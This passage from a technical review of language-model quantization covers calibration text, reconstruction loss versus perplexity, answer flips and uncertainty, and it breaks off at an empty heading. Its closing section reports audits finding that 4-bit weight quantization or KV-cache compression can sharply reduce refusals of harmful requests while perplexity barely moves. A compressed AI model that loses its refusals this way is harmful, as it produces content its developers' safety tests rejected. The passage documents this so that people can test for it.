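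GPTQ's average change at 3 bits is small, but results for individual models range from −0.98 points on Mistral-7B to +1.62 on Qwen3-8B. The Mistral result is partly an artefact, because the calculation with H failed in many layers and the software fell back to plain rounding. Depending on the seed, this happened in 71 to 91 percent of layers with the mixture and 11 to 91 percent with general text. The other five models gained 0.47 points on average, though two of them got worse.

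On Llama-3.1-70B, GPTQ still worked slightly at 2 bits, and its gain of 2.33 points held for every seed. SignRound V2 gained only 0.86 points, but this closed 14 percent of its gap to the unquantized model, about twice GPTQ's share. GPTQ's largest gains were on ARC-Easy (6 points) and HellaSwag (almost 6). It also gained about 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, although the mixture contained no LAMBADA training text.

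### What the added questions contribute

At 2 bits, SignRound V2 improved accuracy mainly on the task families represented in its calibration set. Across five of the models, accuracy rose by 3.86 points on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but by only 0.20 points on the five tasks with no related text in the calibration set. Llama-2-7B gained 5.05 points on the first group and lost 1.19 on the second.

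To test whether the method had learned the answers, Jiang and colleagues made one version of the mixture that marks wrong answers as correct and another that marks no answers. The gain over general text was 1.60 points with correct answers marked, 1.44 points (90 percent as much) with wrong ones and 0.88 points with none.

This makes sense because SignRound V2 only brings each quantized block's output closer to the original block's output on the calibration text, and doesn't train the model to predict the marked answer. A question with a wrong answer attached still produces activations typical of multiple-choice questions. Removing the answer line eliminated almost half of the gain, possibly because the tests score the model at that point in the text.

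Multiple-choice questions from one set of benchmarks also improved accuracy on another benchmark. Adding 32 documents of ARC and OpenBookQA questions to general text raised MMLU accuracy by 1.50 points more than adding 32 documents of MMLU questions, and the gain was larger in 19 of 20 pairs of runs. In a preliminary test with one seed, HellaSwag passages, which have a different format, raised MMLU accuracy by only 0.3 points. The format or the science content that ARC and OpenBookQA share with MMLU could explain their larger gain.

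The benefit didn't extend to GSM8K, a more distant task where a model has to write out its calculations. The 2-bit SignRound V2 models scored 4.8 percent with the mixture and 5.8 percent with general text, while the 3-bit models scored 14.2 and 13.5 percent respectively. Some general ability may even decline. Llama-2-7B's 3-bit accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 72.0 to 70.8 percent.

Another concern is that some test questions may have been in the calibration files. Jiang and colleagues found 8 to 14 matches per file, mostly with OpenBookQA and ARC. They compared only the question text, and some matches are generic phrases, so these may not be full duplicates. The matches are too few to account for the gains directly. No file matched more than 4 of the 1,172 test questions in ARC-Challenge, which could add at most 0.3 points. The worst file for MMLU matched 3 of about 14,000 questions, a negligible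 share. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so 7 matches could add up to 1.4 points. The search would have missed reworded duplicates, and nobody has repeated the tests with the matching questions removed.

The difference in the amount of calibration data probably matters little for SignRound V2. The mixture had 208 documents and the control 200, and enlarging a general set from 128 to 200 documents lowered average 2-bit accuracy by 0.05 points. The AWQ comparison was less even because, in most 4-bit runs, the control supplied about half as many blocks of text as the mixture.

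### Mixing general and target text

For methods that use only H, the argument for a mixture is simple arithmetic. If a share p of the calibration tokens comes from the target domain, then

H = (1 − p) · H_general + p · H_target

and the reconstruction loss of any rounding is the same weighted average of its losses on the two kinds of text. In the earlier example, a weight error in a channel that responds mainly to program code added only 0.0001 to the calibration loss. If a tenth of the tokens are code, it adds 0.1, a thousand times as much, so the method can no longer ignore it. Meanwhile, an error that matters only for general text still counts at 90 percent of its full weight. A small share of target text can therefore expose hidden errors at little cost to everything else. Calibrating on target text alone would hide the errors that matter only elsewhere.

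Jiang and colleagues compared their mixture with a calibration set of 200 randomly chosen question-and-answer items and no general text. For SignRound V2 at 2 bits, the items alone raised average accuracy by 1.46 points and the mixture by 1.93 (against slightly different controls from those in the table above). The two sets differed more in reliability, as the mixture helped in all 24 combinations of model and seed and the items alone in 18. With the items alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 0.86 points, but Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gained more than they did with the mixture. The two sets also divide the questions differently between task families, so the general text may not be the only reason for the difference.

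More target text isn't always better. With one seed, adding 16, 32 or 64 documents of ARC and OpenBookQA questions to the general text gained 1.27, 1.60 and 1.19 points, respectively. Variety doesn't always help either. On five models, the mixture of questions and general text beat ordinary general text by about 1.6 points, a set selected for diversity by 2.01 points and a set of scientific articles by 2.55 points, so neither the diverse set nor the scientific articles seems to have improved on general text. Variety did help GPTQ in the language results, but there the test text was just as varied.

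However, OmniQuant did worse with the mixture than with general text on Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits. Its average over five tasks and four seeds fell from 63.3 percent to 57.7 percent. Jiang and colleagues left this model out of their main averages because several methods had technical problems with it. They don't explain the drop, which is larger than any average gain in the study.

### Why some studies find large effects and others almost none

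Calibration text can recover only accuracy that quantization has lost, so the bit width limits how much it can help. With SignRound V2, the mixture closed 17 percent of the gap to the unquantized models at both 2 and 3 bits. That was a gain of 1.83 points from a gap of about 10.6 at 2 bits, and 0.36 points from a gap of about 2.1 at 3 bits. At 4 bits the gap was less than half a point, so no choice of text could have made much difference. This also explains much of the stability that Williams and Aletras found at 4 bits. Once a model has collapsed, a larger gap no longer means a larger gain, because the method cannot turn better text into usable weights.

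The language study seems to contradict this, with large effects at 4 bits, but its GPTQ models had degraded more than 4-bit models usually do. Their perplexity on English Wikipedia rose by 13 percent. Zhao and colleagues measured a rise of less than 4 percent for the same model and bit width, though their calibration text was closer to the test text. Perplexity rose much more in Hausa and Igbo, by 73 and 66 percent with English calibration, and calibrating with the ten-language set instead improved it by about a quarter.

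The effect of matching also depends on the quantization method. At 3 and 4 bits, most swaps of language or domain changed GPTQ's results more than AWQ's, as expected, since GPTQ uses correlations between channels. But a method can lose a lot of performance without being sensitive to the calibration text. FlatQuant lost 10 points on the 1.5B reasoning model, but replacing WikiText-2 with reasoning text changed its average by less than 0.2.

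The sharpest disagreement is over GPTQ at 3 bits with groups of 128, which gained 9.8 points from new text in Liu and colleagues' study and 0.23 in Jiang and colleagues'. The results probably differ because the two studies changed the calibration text by different amounts and tested different things. Liu and colleagues replaced all of the text, switching from encyclopedia articles to the kind of output they tested. Jiang and colleagues kept 128 general documents, added 80, and averaged over ten tasks, half of which had no related text in the mixture. Their GPTQ models had also lost only about 7 points, compared with 20 in Liu and colleagues' study, and they used damping of 5 percent instead of the usual 1, which makes GPTQ depend slightly less on the sample.

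Average accuracy can change little even when perplexity changes a lot. On Qwen3-1.7B at 3 bits, the mixture raised GPTQ's WikiText-2 perplexity from 53.0 to 71.5 but lowered average accuracy by only 0.84 points. A user who tested only multiple-choice questions would conclude that GPTQ is robust to the choice of text, despite the large rise in perplexity.

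## When reconstruction loss and perplexity mislead

Quantization methods minimize reconstruction loss, and researchers usually judge the result by perplexity. Both are proxies for how well the model does the tasks users need, but a change that lowers reconstruction loss can raise perplexity, and one that lowers perplexity can make the model worse at those tasks.

### Lower layer loss, higher perplexity

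Zhao and colleagues, who developed DRQ, tested whether lowering one layer's reconstruction loss also lowers perplexity. They quantized Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 3 bits with AWQ, calibrating on WikiText-2. They then searched for integer codes that would lower a single layer's loss, keeping the scales, zero points and all other layers fixed. With 16 layers and two calibration sets, this gave 32 cases. In 18 of them, the lower loss came with a higher perplexity on the same calibration text, so a difference between calibration and test text can't explain the increase.

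A second experiment covered all 112 linear layers and measured perplexity on WikiText-2 text not used for calibration. In each row of a layer, Zhao and colleagues found the single code change that most lowered reconstruction loss. They ranked these changes and made five versions of each layer, applying the best 1/256, 1/128, 1/64, 1/32 and 1/16 of them. This gave 560 modified layers each for AWQ and GPTQ. Reconstruction loss fell in every case, but perplexity rose in 413 cases with AWQ (74 percent) and 264 with GPTQ (47 percent).

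For GPTQ, a lower layer loss predicted the direction of the change in perplexity about as well as chance. For AWQ, perplexity usually rose when layer loss fell. The 560 cases aren't independent, since the five versions of each layer share many of their changes. The counts also don't measure the size of the effects. In one AWQ example, further lowering a single layer's loss raised perplexity on C4 by only 0.69 percent.

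AWQ may do worse here because it has already rounded every scaled weight to the nearest grid value. Changing a code moves that weight further from its original value, so it can lower the loss only by cancelling errors in other weights. This cancellation depends on the correlations in the sample. GPTQ has moved many weights away from their nearest grid values, so some of the changes move them back. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

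The damage can be much greater when the search changes every layer. Zhao and colleagues applied it to a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 16 to 256 calibration sequences from WikiText-2 or C4. The more text they used, the further the search reduced the loss below GPTQ's, yet perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. This model normally works well at 4 bits, with a perplexity of 11.96 compared with 11.05 unquantized. The same search lowered perplexity when DRQ's penalty was switched on, so the search procedure alone doesn't explain the increase.

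Overfitting may account for part of the damage, since Zhao and colleagues measured the layer loss only on each run's own calibration activations. But the damage can also occur without overfitting to a small sample. They proved that more calibration text can leave the wrong rounding in place, and the proof also applies when the measure of quality is the model's next-token loss, even on text from the same source.

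### Why squared error is only a proxy

Suppose quantization changes a layer's output for one token by δ = Ex. If the change is small, the model's next-token loss changes by approximately

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀMδ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and M is the matrix of second derivatives. Reconstruction loss uses δᵀδ instead. It leaves out the first term and treats every output as equally important for every token.

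A rounding with lower reconstruction loss can raise the model's loss more if the model is more sensitive to some of a layer's outputs than to others. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the model's loss rises by the squared error in the first plus 0.01 times the squared error in the second. A rounding with errors of 0.1 and 1 has a reconstruction loss of 1.01 and raises the model's loss by 0.02. Another, with errors of 0.5 and 0.1, has a reconstruction loss of only 0.26 but raises the model's loss by 0.25.

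In *WaterSIC*, Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) found four intermediate channels in Qwen3-8B with unusually large weights. Setting those weights to zero in the unquantized model raised its WikiText-2 perplexity by less than 0.01. Their removal would still produce a large squared error, because weights that large normally produce large outputs.

Tokens also differ in importance. Later tokens often attend strongly to the first token in a sequence, so an error there can spread to many of them. But the first token in a sequence of 2,048 contributes only 0.05 percent of the terms in the average. When calibrating the layers that compute attention, Lifar and colleagues therefore weight each token by the attention it receives.

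These layers are also difficult to quantize because the non-linear softmax function turns their outputs into attention weights and can amplify small errors. On Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits, Lifar and colleagues added a correction for errors inherited from earlier layers. The correction reduced the error at the inputs of most layers but increased it just after the attention step in several blocks. They solved this by tuning the calibration to minimize the error after attention instead of the error in each layer's output.

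The missing first term, gᵀδ, matters most when other layers already contain errors. Averaged over the text, it equals the layer's weight errors multiplied by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to those weights. Training brings this gradient close to zero on text like the training data, so the term is small if only one layer is quantized. In the single-layer experiments, however, all the other layers were already at 3 bits. In that case the gradient is generally not near zero, and some of the layer's errors may offset errors elsewhere. Bringing the layer closer to its original output can then remove an error that was offsetting another, as in the earlier example with weights of 1.1 and 0.9.

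### Layer loss and task accuracy

Jiang and colleagues compared reconstruction error with task accuracy in their experiment on adding test-like questions to general calibration text. Losses on different calibration sets aren't comparable, so they measured the error of both versions of each model on the same 128 general documents from the Pile. The table shows the average effect of switching from general text to the mixture. The last column counts the models for which one measure improved and the other got worse.

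| Method | Bits | Change in reconstruction error | Change in accuracy (points) | Measures disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 3 | +7.8% | −0.04 | 4 of 6 |
| GPTQ | 3 | +3.9% | +0.23 | 2 of 6 |
| OmniQuant | 2 | −0.2% | +1.78 | 3 of 5 |
| SignRound V2 | 2 | −5.1% | +1.83 | 2 of 6 |
| AQLM | 2 | +5.8% | +0.73 | 5 of 6 |

The two measures disagreed in 16 of 29 cases, again about as often as expected by chance. The conflict was clearest for AQLM, whose error rose on all six models while accuracy improved on five.

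This evidence is weaker than that from the single-layer experiments. Many of the accuracy changes are tiny, especially with AWQ, so whether they are gains or losses is largely due to chance. The reference documents also come from the same collection as the general calibration text, which favours the models calibrated on that text alone. AQLM may have reproduced the original model's outputs better on questions and worse on general prose, which would explain both results without any conflict between layer loss and accuracy. Measuring the error on questions as well would show whether this happened.

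Jiang and colleagues also ran a second optimization pass on some quantized models. It lowered the loss it was minimizing but worsened 15 of 20 accuracy results. But the pass started from already-quantized weights, which changed the reconstruction problem. The result therefore doesn't show how a lower loss on the original problem would have affected accuracy.

Next-token loss may predict accuracy better. Across five models quantized to 2 bits with SignRound V2, the correlation between the reduction in WikiText loss and the gain in accuracy was 0.78. With only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

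### Testing on the calibration corpus

Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, and many quantization studies calibrate and test on different parts of WikiText-2. Lifar and colleagues measured how much this makes a quantized model look better than it is. Their method, WaterSIC, is a variant of GPTQ that gives each column of weights its own grid step and compresses the codes losslessly, so its bit widths are averages. They quantized Llama-3.2-1B to 2 bits, calibrating on 1,189 sequences from either WikiText-2 or RedPajama.

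| Calibration text | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantized model | 9.73 | 12.77 |
| WikiText-2 | 16.19 | 37.73 |
| RedPajama | 27.43 | 30.33 |

Calibrating on Wikipedia instead of RedPajama gave a much better result on WikiText-2 but a worse one on C4. With Wikipedia calibration, the quantized model's next-token loss rose by 0.51 on WikiText-2 and by 1.08 on C4, so WikiText-2, the usual test, showed less than half of the damage found on C4. C4 isn't simply harder for a quantized model, because with RedPajama calibration the loss rose less on C4 (0.87) than on WikiText-2 (1.04). However, RedPajama contains text from C4, so this second comparison is also biased.

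The same pattern appears at higher bit widths. With WikiText-2 calibration, loss rose about twice as much on C4 as on WikiText-2, both at 3 bits (0.178 versus 0.083) and at 4 bits (0.044 versus 0.019). At 4 bits the gap matters little in practice because both increases are small.

Fine-tuning on the corpus used to measure perplexity can hide the damage from quantization completely. Lifar and colleagues' method quantizes a model and can then adjust the scales of each layer's rows and columns to bring its predictions closer to the original's. They quantized Qwen3-8B to 3.125 bits, using WikiText-2 for both calibration and fine-tuning. WikiText-2 perplexity was 9.73, the same as before quantization, but C4 perplexity rose from 13.30 to 13.83 and MMLU accuracy fell from 73.0 to 70.4 percent. At 4.125 bits, WikiText-2 perplexity was slightly better than the original's, at 9.67, while C4 perplexity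 and MMLU accuracy were slightly worse.

The choice of test corpus can also change which method looks best. Lifar and colleagues calibrated two 2-bit WaterSIC versions of Llama-2-7B on WikiText-2 and compared them with published results for AQLM and for PV-Tuning, which also fine-tunes the compressed model.

| Method | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 5.12 | 6.63 |
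| PV-Tuning | 5.84 | 7.62 |
| WaterSIC, fine-tuned on WikiText-2 | 5.86 | 9.29 |
| WaterSIC, fine-tuned on C4 | 5.98 | 8.73 |
| AQLM | 6.64 | 8.56 |

On WikiText-2, the first WaterSIC version has about the same perplexity as PV-Tuning and clearly beats AQLM. On C4, however, its perplexity is 22 percent higher than PV-Tuning's and higher than AQLM's. Fine-tuning on C4 instead raises perplexity by 0.12 on WikiText-2 but lowers it by 0.56 on C4.

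The calibration text that gives a quantized model the lower perplexity at first can leave it with the higher perplexity after fine-tuning, even on the same corpus. When Lifar and colleagues fine-tuned the two 2-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B on WikiText-2, the version calibrated on RedPajama improved from a perplexity of 27.43 to 12.51 on WikiText-2. The version calibrated on WikiText-2 started with a much lower perplexity but reached only 13.59.

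A second corpus can give a better indication of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues quantized Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 3 bits with six methods, all calibrated on WikiText-2. One of them, ParoQuant, applies learned rotations to pairs of input channels before rounding. The table lists the methods in order of accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy, seven tests | C4 perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
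| ParoQuant | 63.0% | 20.31 | 13.56 |
| AWQ | 61.7% | 20.80 | 15.19 |
| GPTAQ | 60.8% | 20.97 | 14.94 |
| OmniQuant | 60.1% | 21.23 | 14.52 |
| Round-to-nearest | 58.0% | 26.96 | 17.97 |
| GPTQ | 55.8% | 30.34 | 15.74 |

C4 perplexity ranks all six methods in the same order as accuracy does. WikiText-2 perplexity reverses the order of AWQ, GPTAQ and OmniQuant, and gives GPTQ a clearly better score than round-to-nearest, although GPTQ is worse on both C4 perplexity and accuracy. But C4 perplexity doesn't always agree with accuracy. On the 1B model at 3 bits, GPTQ had lower perplexity than AWQ on both WikiText-2 and C4 (28.84 versus 32.73 on C4), yet its accuracy was 2 points lower.

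### Perplexity and task accuracy

Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to each actual next token, while a multiple-choice score depends on which answer gets the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and the best wrong answer 0.30. If quantization halves both, the loss on the correct answer rises by 0.69, but the correct answer still ranks first. If quantization changes them to 0.34 and 0.36, the loss rises by only 0.16, but the wrong answer now ranks first. Perplexity also averages over every token in a text, and most of those tokens have little to do with the abilities a test measures.

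In Kim and colleagues' 2-bit tests, models with similar perplexity often differed widely in accuracy. One method they tested, OWQ, combines GPTQ's corrections with higher precision for a few sensitive channels. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its perplexity was 15.80, lower than DASH-Q's 16.98, but it scored 42.5 percent on eight tests, while DASH-Q scored 56.5 percent. On Qwen3-14B, the perplexities of DASH-Q, QuIP, QuaRot and OWQ were all between 11.38 and 11.85, but DASH-Q scored about 10 points higher than the other three.

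Kim and colleagues see these gaps as further evidence that GPTQ-type corrections fit noise. But they measured perplexity only on WikiText-2, the source of their calibration text. If the corrections had fitted Wikipedia too closely, perplexity on C4 might have shown the same gap as the accuracy tests. The problem would then be the choice of test text more than perplexity itself.

The same problem affects comparisons between bit widths. In the results that Lifar and colleagues collected for Qwen3-8B, the fine-tuned WaterSIC model at 2.125 bits had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 10.18, below the 12.77 of the GPTQ model at 3.125 bits. But it scored 61.7 percent on MMLU, while the GPTQ model scored 65.8 percent. The WaterSIC model was calibrated and fine-tuned on WikiText-2, whereas the GPTQ model was not fine-tuned.

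### Conflicting results for 3-bit GPTQ

Kim and colleagues' 3-bit tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show the most extreme mismatch between perplexity and accuracy. GPTQ had a better perplexity than AWQ (8.33 compared with 8.90), but its average accuracy was only 40.4 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for AWQ. Round-to-nearest had the worst perplexity of the three, at 11.02, but still scored 59.7 percent.

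Zhao and colleagues quantized the same model to 3 bits with GPTQ and measured an average accuracy of 68.5 percent. They averaged seven tests instead of eight and used groups of 128 weights instead of 64. Both studies include PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, BoolQ and the two parts of ARC, and averaging only these six tests removes most of the difference in tasks.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
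|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 75.8% | 75.5% |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| QuaRot, 3 bits | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 43.5% | 70.4% |

The studies agree to within about 2 points on everything except GPTQ, where they differ by 27. Group size can't explain this, because Kim and colleagues used smaller groups, which should help. The calibration sets were the same size and came from the same source. The two studies' GPTQ perplexities, 8.33 and 8.60, also differ by about as much as expected from the group sizes.

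An implementation problem is therefore a likely explanation. QuaRot, which also relies on GPTQ-type corrections, worked well in both studies. Kim and colleagues' GPTQ model scored 39.8 percent on BoolQ, close to the 37.8 percent a model would get by always answering "no". Accuracy this poor usually comes with much higher perplexity. In von Berg and colleagues' comparison of scale rules, for example, 3-bit GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored below 50 percent only when their perplexity was above 40.

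Kim and colleagues' GPTQ model may also have fit Wikipedia so closely that it failed on other text. Measuring its perplexity on C4 would help to test this. Zhao and colleagues' GPTQ model had a C4 perplexity of 15.39. A similar value for Kim and colleagues' model would suggest a fault in the accuracy tests, while a much higher one would suggest a problem with the quantized weights.

The 23-point accuracy gap between GPTQ and AWQ conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' tests of the same model. GPTQ also had the better WikiText-2 perplexity in those tests, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than AWQ's. Until someone resolves the conflict, the 23-point gap is poor evidence of how far perplexity and accuracy can diverge.

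## What test results can establish about a compressed model

The two 3-bit GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored 27 points apart had calibration sets of the same size from the same source. A test result therefore applies to the tested file and may not hold for another file with the same label. Tests of the unquantized original are even weaker evidence, because they show roughly the best that a compressed copy can do but not how close a particular copy comes to it.

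The tests a user needs depend on what they want to claim about the compressed model. The weakest claim is that it hasn't collapsed. A stronger one is that it keeps a particular ability, such as writing Python or following instructions. The strongest is that it behaves like the original on individual inputs. A user can rely on checks already done on the original, such as safety tests, only if this last claim is true.

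### From a working model to a particular ability

A small test can rule out a collapse. With 400 multiple-choice questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 2.5 points, small enough to distinguish 60 percent accuracy from the 25 percent expected from guessing. Perplexity on text unrelated to the calibration set would also reveal a collapse, but it can't establish much more, as the earlier comparisons with accuracy showed.

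Knowing the bit width and the original model's score can't replace testing the compressed model. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) made 4-bit versions of models with 1 to 405 billion weights. On six standard tests, the average score of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 models fell by less than a point. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell by 5.7 points with AWQ and 10.1 with GPTQ, and the GPTQ version's score on GSM8K dropped from 33.4 to 8.0 percent.

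An average can also hide the loss of one ability, which only a test of that ability would reveal. The AWQ version of Llama-3.1-405B averaged 82.2 on the same six tests, slightly above the original's 81.9. But its score fell from 76.2 to 47.5 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer.

The 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-70B lost 8.8 points on IFEval and 13.7 on GPQA, while a 4-bit version made with the same tool lost 2.8 and 2.4. Rounding to 8 bits should do less harm than rounding to 4, so the 8-bit version's larger losses are more likely due to a fault in the file or its evaluation than to the rounding.

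### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

Two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), by Dutta and colleagues, measures this with "flips", the percentage of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of the quantized models in the study stayed within 1 percent of the original model's accuracy, but nearly all the quantization schemes caused substantial flips. For Llama-2-70B at 4 bits, 3 to 8 percent of answers flipped.

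If a share v of the answers flips, and a share f of those flips are gains, accuracy changes by

v · (2f − 1)

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the share of answers that flip between right and wrong from the share of those flips that are gains. If 8 percent of answers flip and half of the flips are gains, accuracy doesn't change. If only 40 percent of the flips are gains, accuracy falls by 1.6 points.

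Comparing the models question by question also gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy. If 8 percent of 1,000 questions flip, the standard error of the change is about 0.9 points. It would be 2.2 points if the two models had answered different sets of 1,000 questions, with accuracies near 50 percent.

Changing the software that runs a model can flip some of its choices even when the precision stays the same. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 8-bit copies of three models with the originals on 307,900 decisions. The copies made the same choice as the originals about 99 percent of the time, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points. In a smaller test of 1,200 decisions with the largest model, switching only the software changed about 10 choices, and switching only the precision changed about as many. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland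 that reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and by changes in software or batch size.

The calibration sample is another source of flips. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tests 8-bit image classifiers. Where quantization preserved accuracy, it still changed 2.4 to 4.1 percent of decisions. Two copies calibrated on different sets of 256 images disagreed with each other about as often as with the original. If their flips had been unrelated, the copies would have disagreed about twice as often, so roughly half of each copy's flips depended on which images were in the calibration set. That share may differ for language models at 3 or 2 bits.

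Most flips occur in close decisions. If quantization changes the score of every option by less than half the gap between the top two, the top option stays the same. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which score the replies of other models. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 89 to 100 percent of flips occurred where the original model's preference margin was less than twice the typical size of the quantization noise. A test made up of easy questions will therefore reveal few flips, even if the quantized model is unreliable on hard ones.

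An absence of flips isn't always reassuring either. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), two small models scored exactly 62.2 percent on BoolQ with no flips at every precision down to a 2-bit format, because they gave a single answer to all the questions both before and after quantization.

### Uncertainty and abstention

Quantization can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Suppose the original model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the quantized model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The answer is the same, but a system that refers low-confidence answers to a person would no longer refer this one.

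In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of calibration text can preserve such uncertainty. They used GPTQ to quantize eight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, to 4 bits, changing only the calibration text. Their main test used 1,000 questions from SQuAD2, in which the model reads a passage and decides whether it contains the answer, a decision it must get right to abstain correctly.

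Their method selects the calibration text as follows:

1. Run the original model on 1,024 training questions, half from SQuAD2 and half from ARC-Challenge.
2. Give each question a doubt score of 1 minus the difference between the two highest option probabilities. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.98, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10.
3. Take the 96 questions with the highest scores, and attach the original model's preferred option or options to each.
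4. Add 32 samples of ordinary text or random questions, and run GPTQ as usual.

The table shows how closely the compressed copies matched their originals on SQuAD2, averaged over the eight models. The last column is the average change in the share of questions that a model classified as answerable.

| Calibration text | Same decision as the original | Change in share judged answerable |
|---|---|---|
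| WikiText | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| C4 | 75.9% | 20.3 points |
| Random questions | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| 50% doubtful questions | 81.4% | 16.0 points |
| 75% doubtful questions | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100% doubtful questions | 80.8% | 16.6 points |

Switching from WikiText to random questions accounted for 8.2 of the 10.5 points of improvement. The evidence for selecting doubtful questions is weaker. The mixture with 75 percent doubtful questions did better than those with 50 or 100 percent, but Yang and colleagues built the calibration files with a single seed, so part of its advantage could be due to chance.

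The best mixture's advantage over WikiText doesn't depend on Llama-3.2-1B, which did far worse than the other models. The averages with and without it imply that, even with the best mixture, its compressed copy made the same decision as the original on only about 24 percent of questions. Without this model, the best mixture's average agreement rises to 93.6 percent. With WikiText, the other seven models can't have averaged more than 85.1 percent, even if the compressed 1B model never agreed with the original.

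The amount of calibration text may explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues used at most 128 samples of 512 tokens, a quarter of the usual total, so a larger general set might have done better.

The 75 percent mixture was the best calibration text for SQuAD2, but on six other question sets it gave 81.8 percent agreement, compared with 83.6 percent for randomly chosen task questions. NF4, a 4-bit format that uses no calibration text, did better than both, at 86.4 percent. The choice of text mattered less for AWQ, as it did when the language or domain changed. AWQ's agreement on SQuAD2 ranged only from 84.0 to 85.6 percent across four calibration sets, and WikiText gave the highest accuracy.

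Adjusting the probabilities after quantization can't completely undo these changes. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the scores by the same number. This can correct a model that is too confident overall, but it never changes which option ranks first, so it can't restore an answer that quantization changed.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Chat models learn during training to refuse harmful requests, and developers usually test this on the unquantized model. Quantization methods do not treat refusals differently from other outputs. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the quantized model will refuse the same requests.

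Early results were mixed. According to the summary in *Silent Alarm* (2026), *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev and colleagues, 2025) audited 66 quantized models and found that no method was consistently the safest.

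*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) audited 51 combinations of model and format across six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, a measure of text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 10 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 combinations quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, where refusals fell by 12 to 68 points.

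Refusal rates also changed more at lower precision within GGUF, a family of formats popular on personal computers. Based on a judge model's labels, the largest change in any model's refusal rate was 2.7 percentage points in a 4-bit format, 8.2 in a 3-bit one and 16.4 in a 2-bit one. But the largest changes with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ were over 50 points, so the number of bits doesn't explain the differences between methods.

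The quality measures in this audit were weak because they mainly compared the wording of replies with reference texts. One such score rose by 8 points for the two Llama-3.2-1B copies that lost the most refusals, which is unlikely to be a real improvement. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 4-bit copies of that model lost 6 to 10 points on ordinary tasks, so task tests might have flagged some of the copies that looked sound by the audit's measures.

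Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how much of the change in safety behaviour after quantization is noise. In three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, 8-bit quantization changed the judged outcome on 3 to 10 percent of harmful prompts, but the changes went in both directions and did not significantly shift the overall rate.

At 4 bits, two of the three models shifted in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of adversarial harmful requests, down from 45.0 percent before quantization. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often in a separate stress test, by 6.2 points according to a judge model and 19.4 points according to human labels. The third model showed no significant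 shift.

To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random or shuffled ones. Over six such versions, the average shift was close to zero for both models. Reversing the sign of every real error shifted both models in the opposite direction, though neither shift was significant on its own. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors.

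Likelihood tests can miss such an effect. When Kaya scaled the real errors to half their size and applied them to Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity on the original model's harmless replies rose by only about 0.5 percent, but compliance fell by 5.8 points.

This also helps explain why audits disagree about the same model. Kadadekar found that 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often. Kaya's GPTQ copy instead complied 5.2 points less often, and the AWQ copy showed no clear change. The audits also used different prompts, so the rounding errors may not be the only reason.

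Quantization can also change a model's safety in one language and not in another. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), GPTQ lowered one model's safety score by 0.1 points on English prompts, 6.8 on Korean and 9.1 on Arabic. With AWQ, the score rose by 0.6 points in English and fell by 1.1 in Korean and 3.8 in Arabic. Calibration on mostly English text could produce this pattern, but so could weaker safety training in Korean and Arabic.

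Compressing the key-value cache, a model's running memory, can separately cause it to stop refusing harmful requests. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) stored only the cache at 4 bits and left the weights at 16. Mistral-7B then complied with 15.2 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. A user who compresses both the weights and the cache needs to test them together.

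### What remains unknown about calibration text and safety

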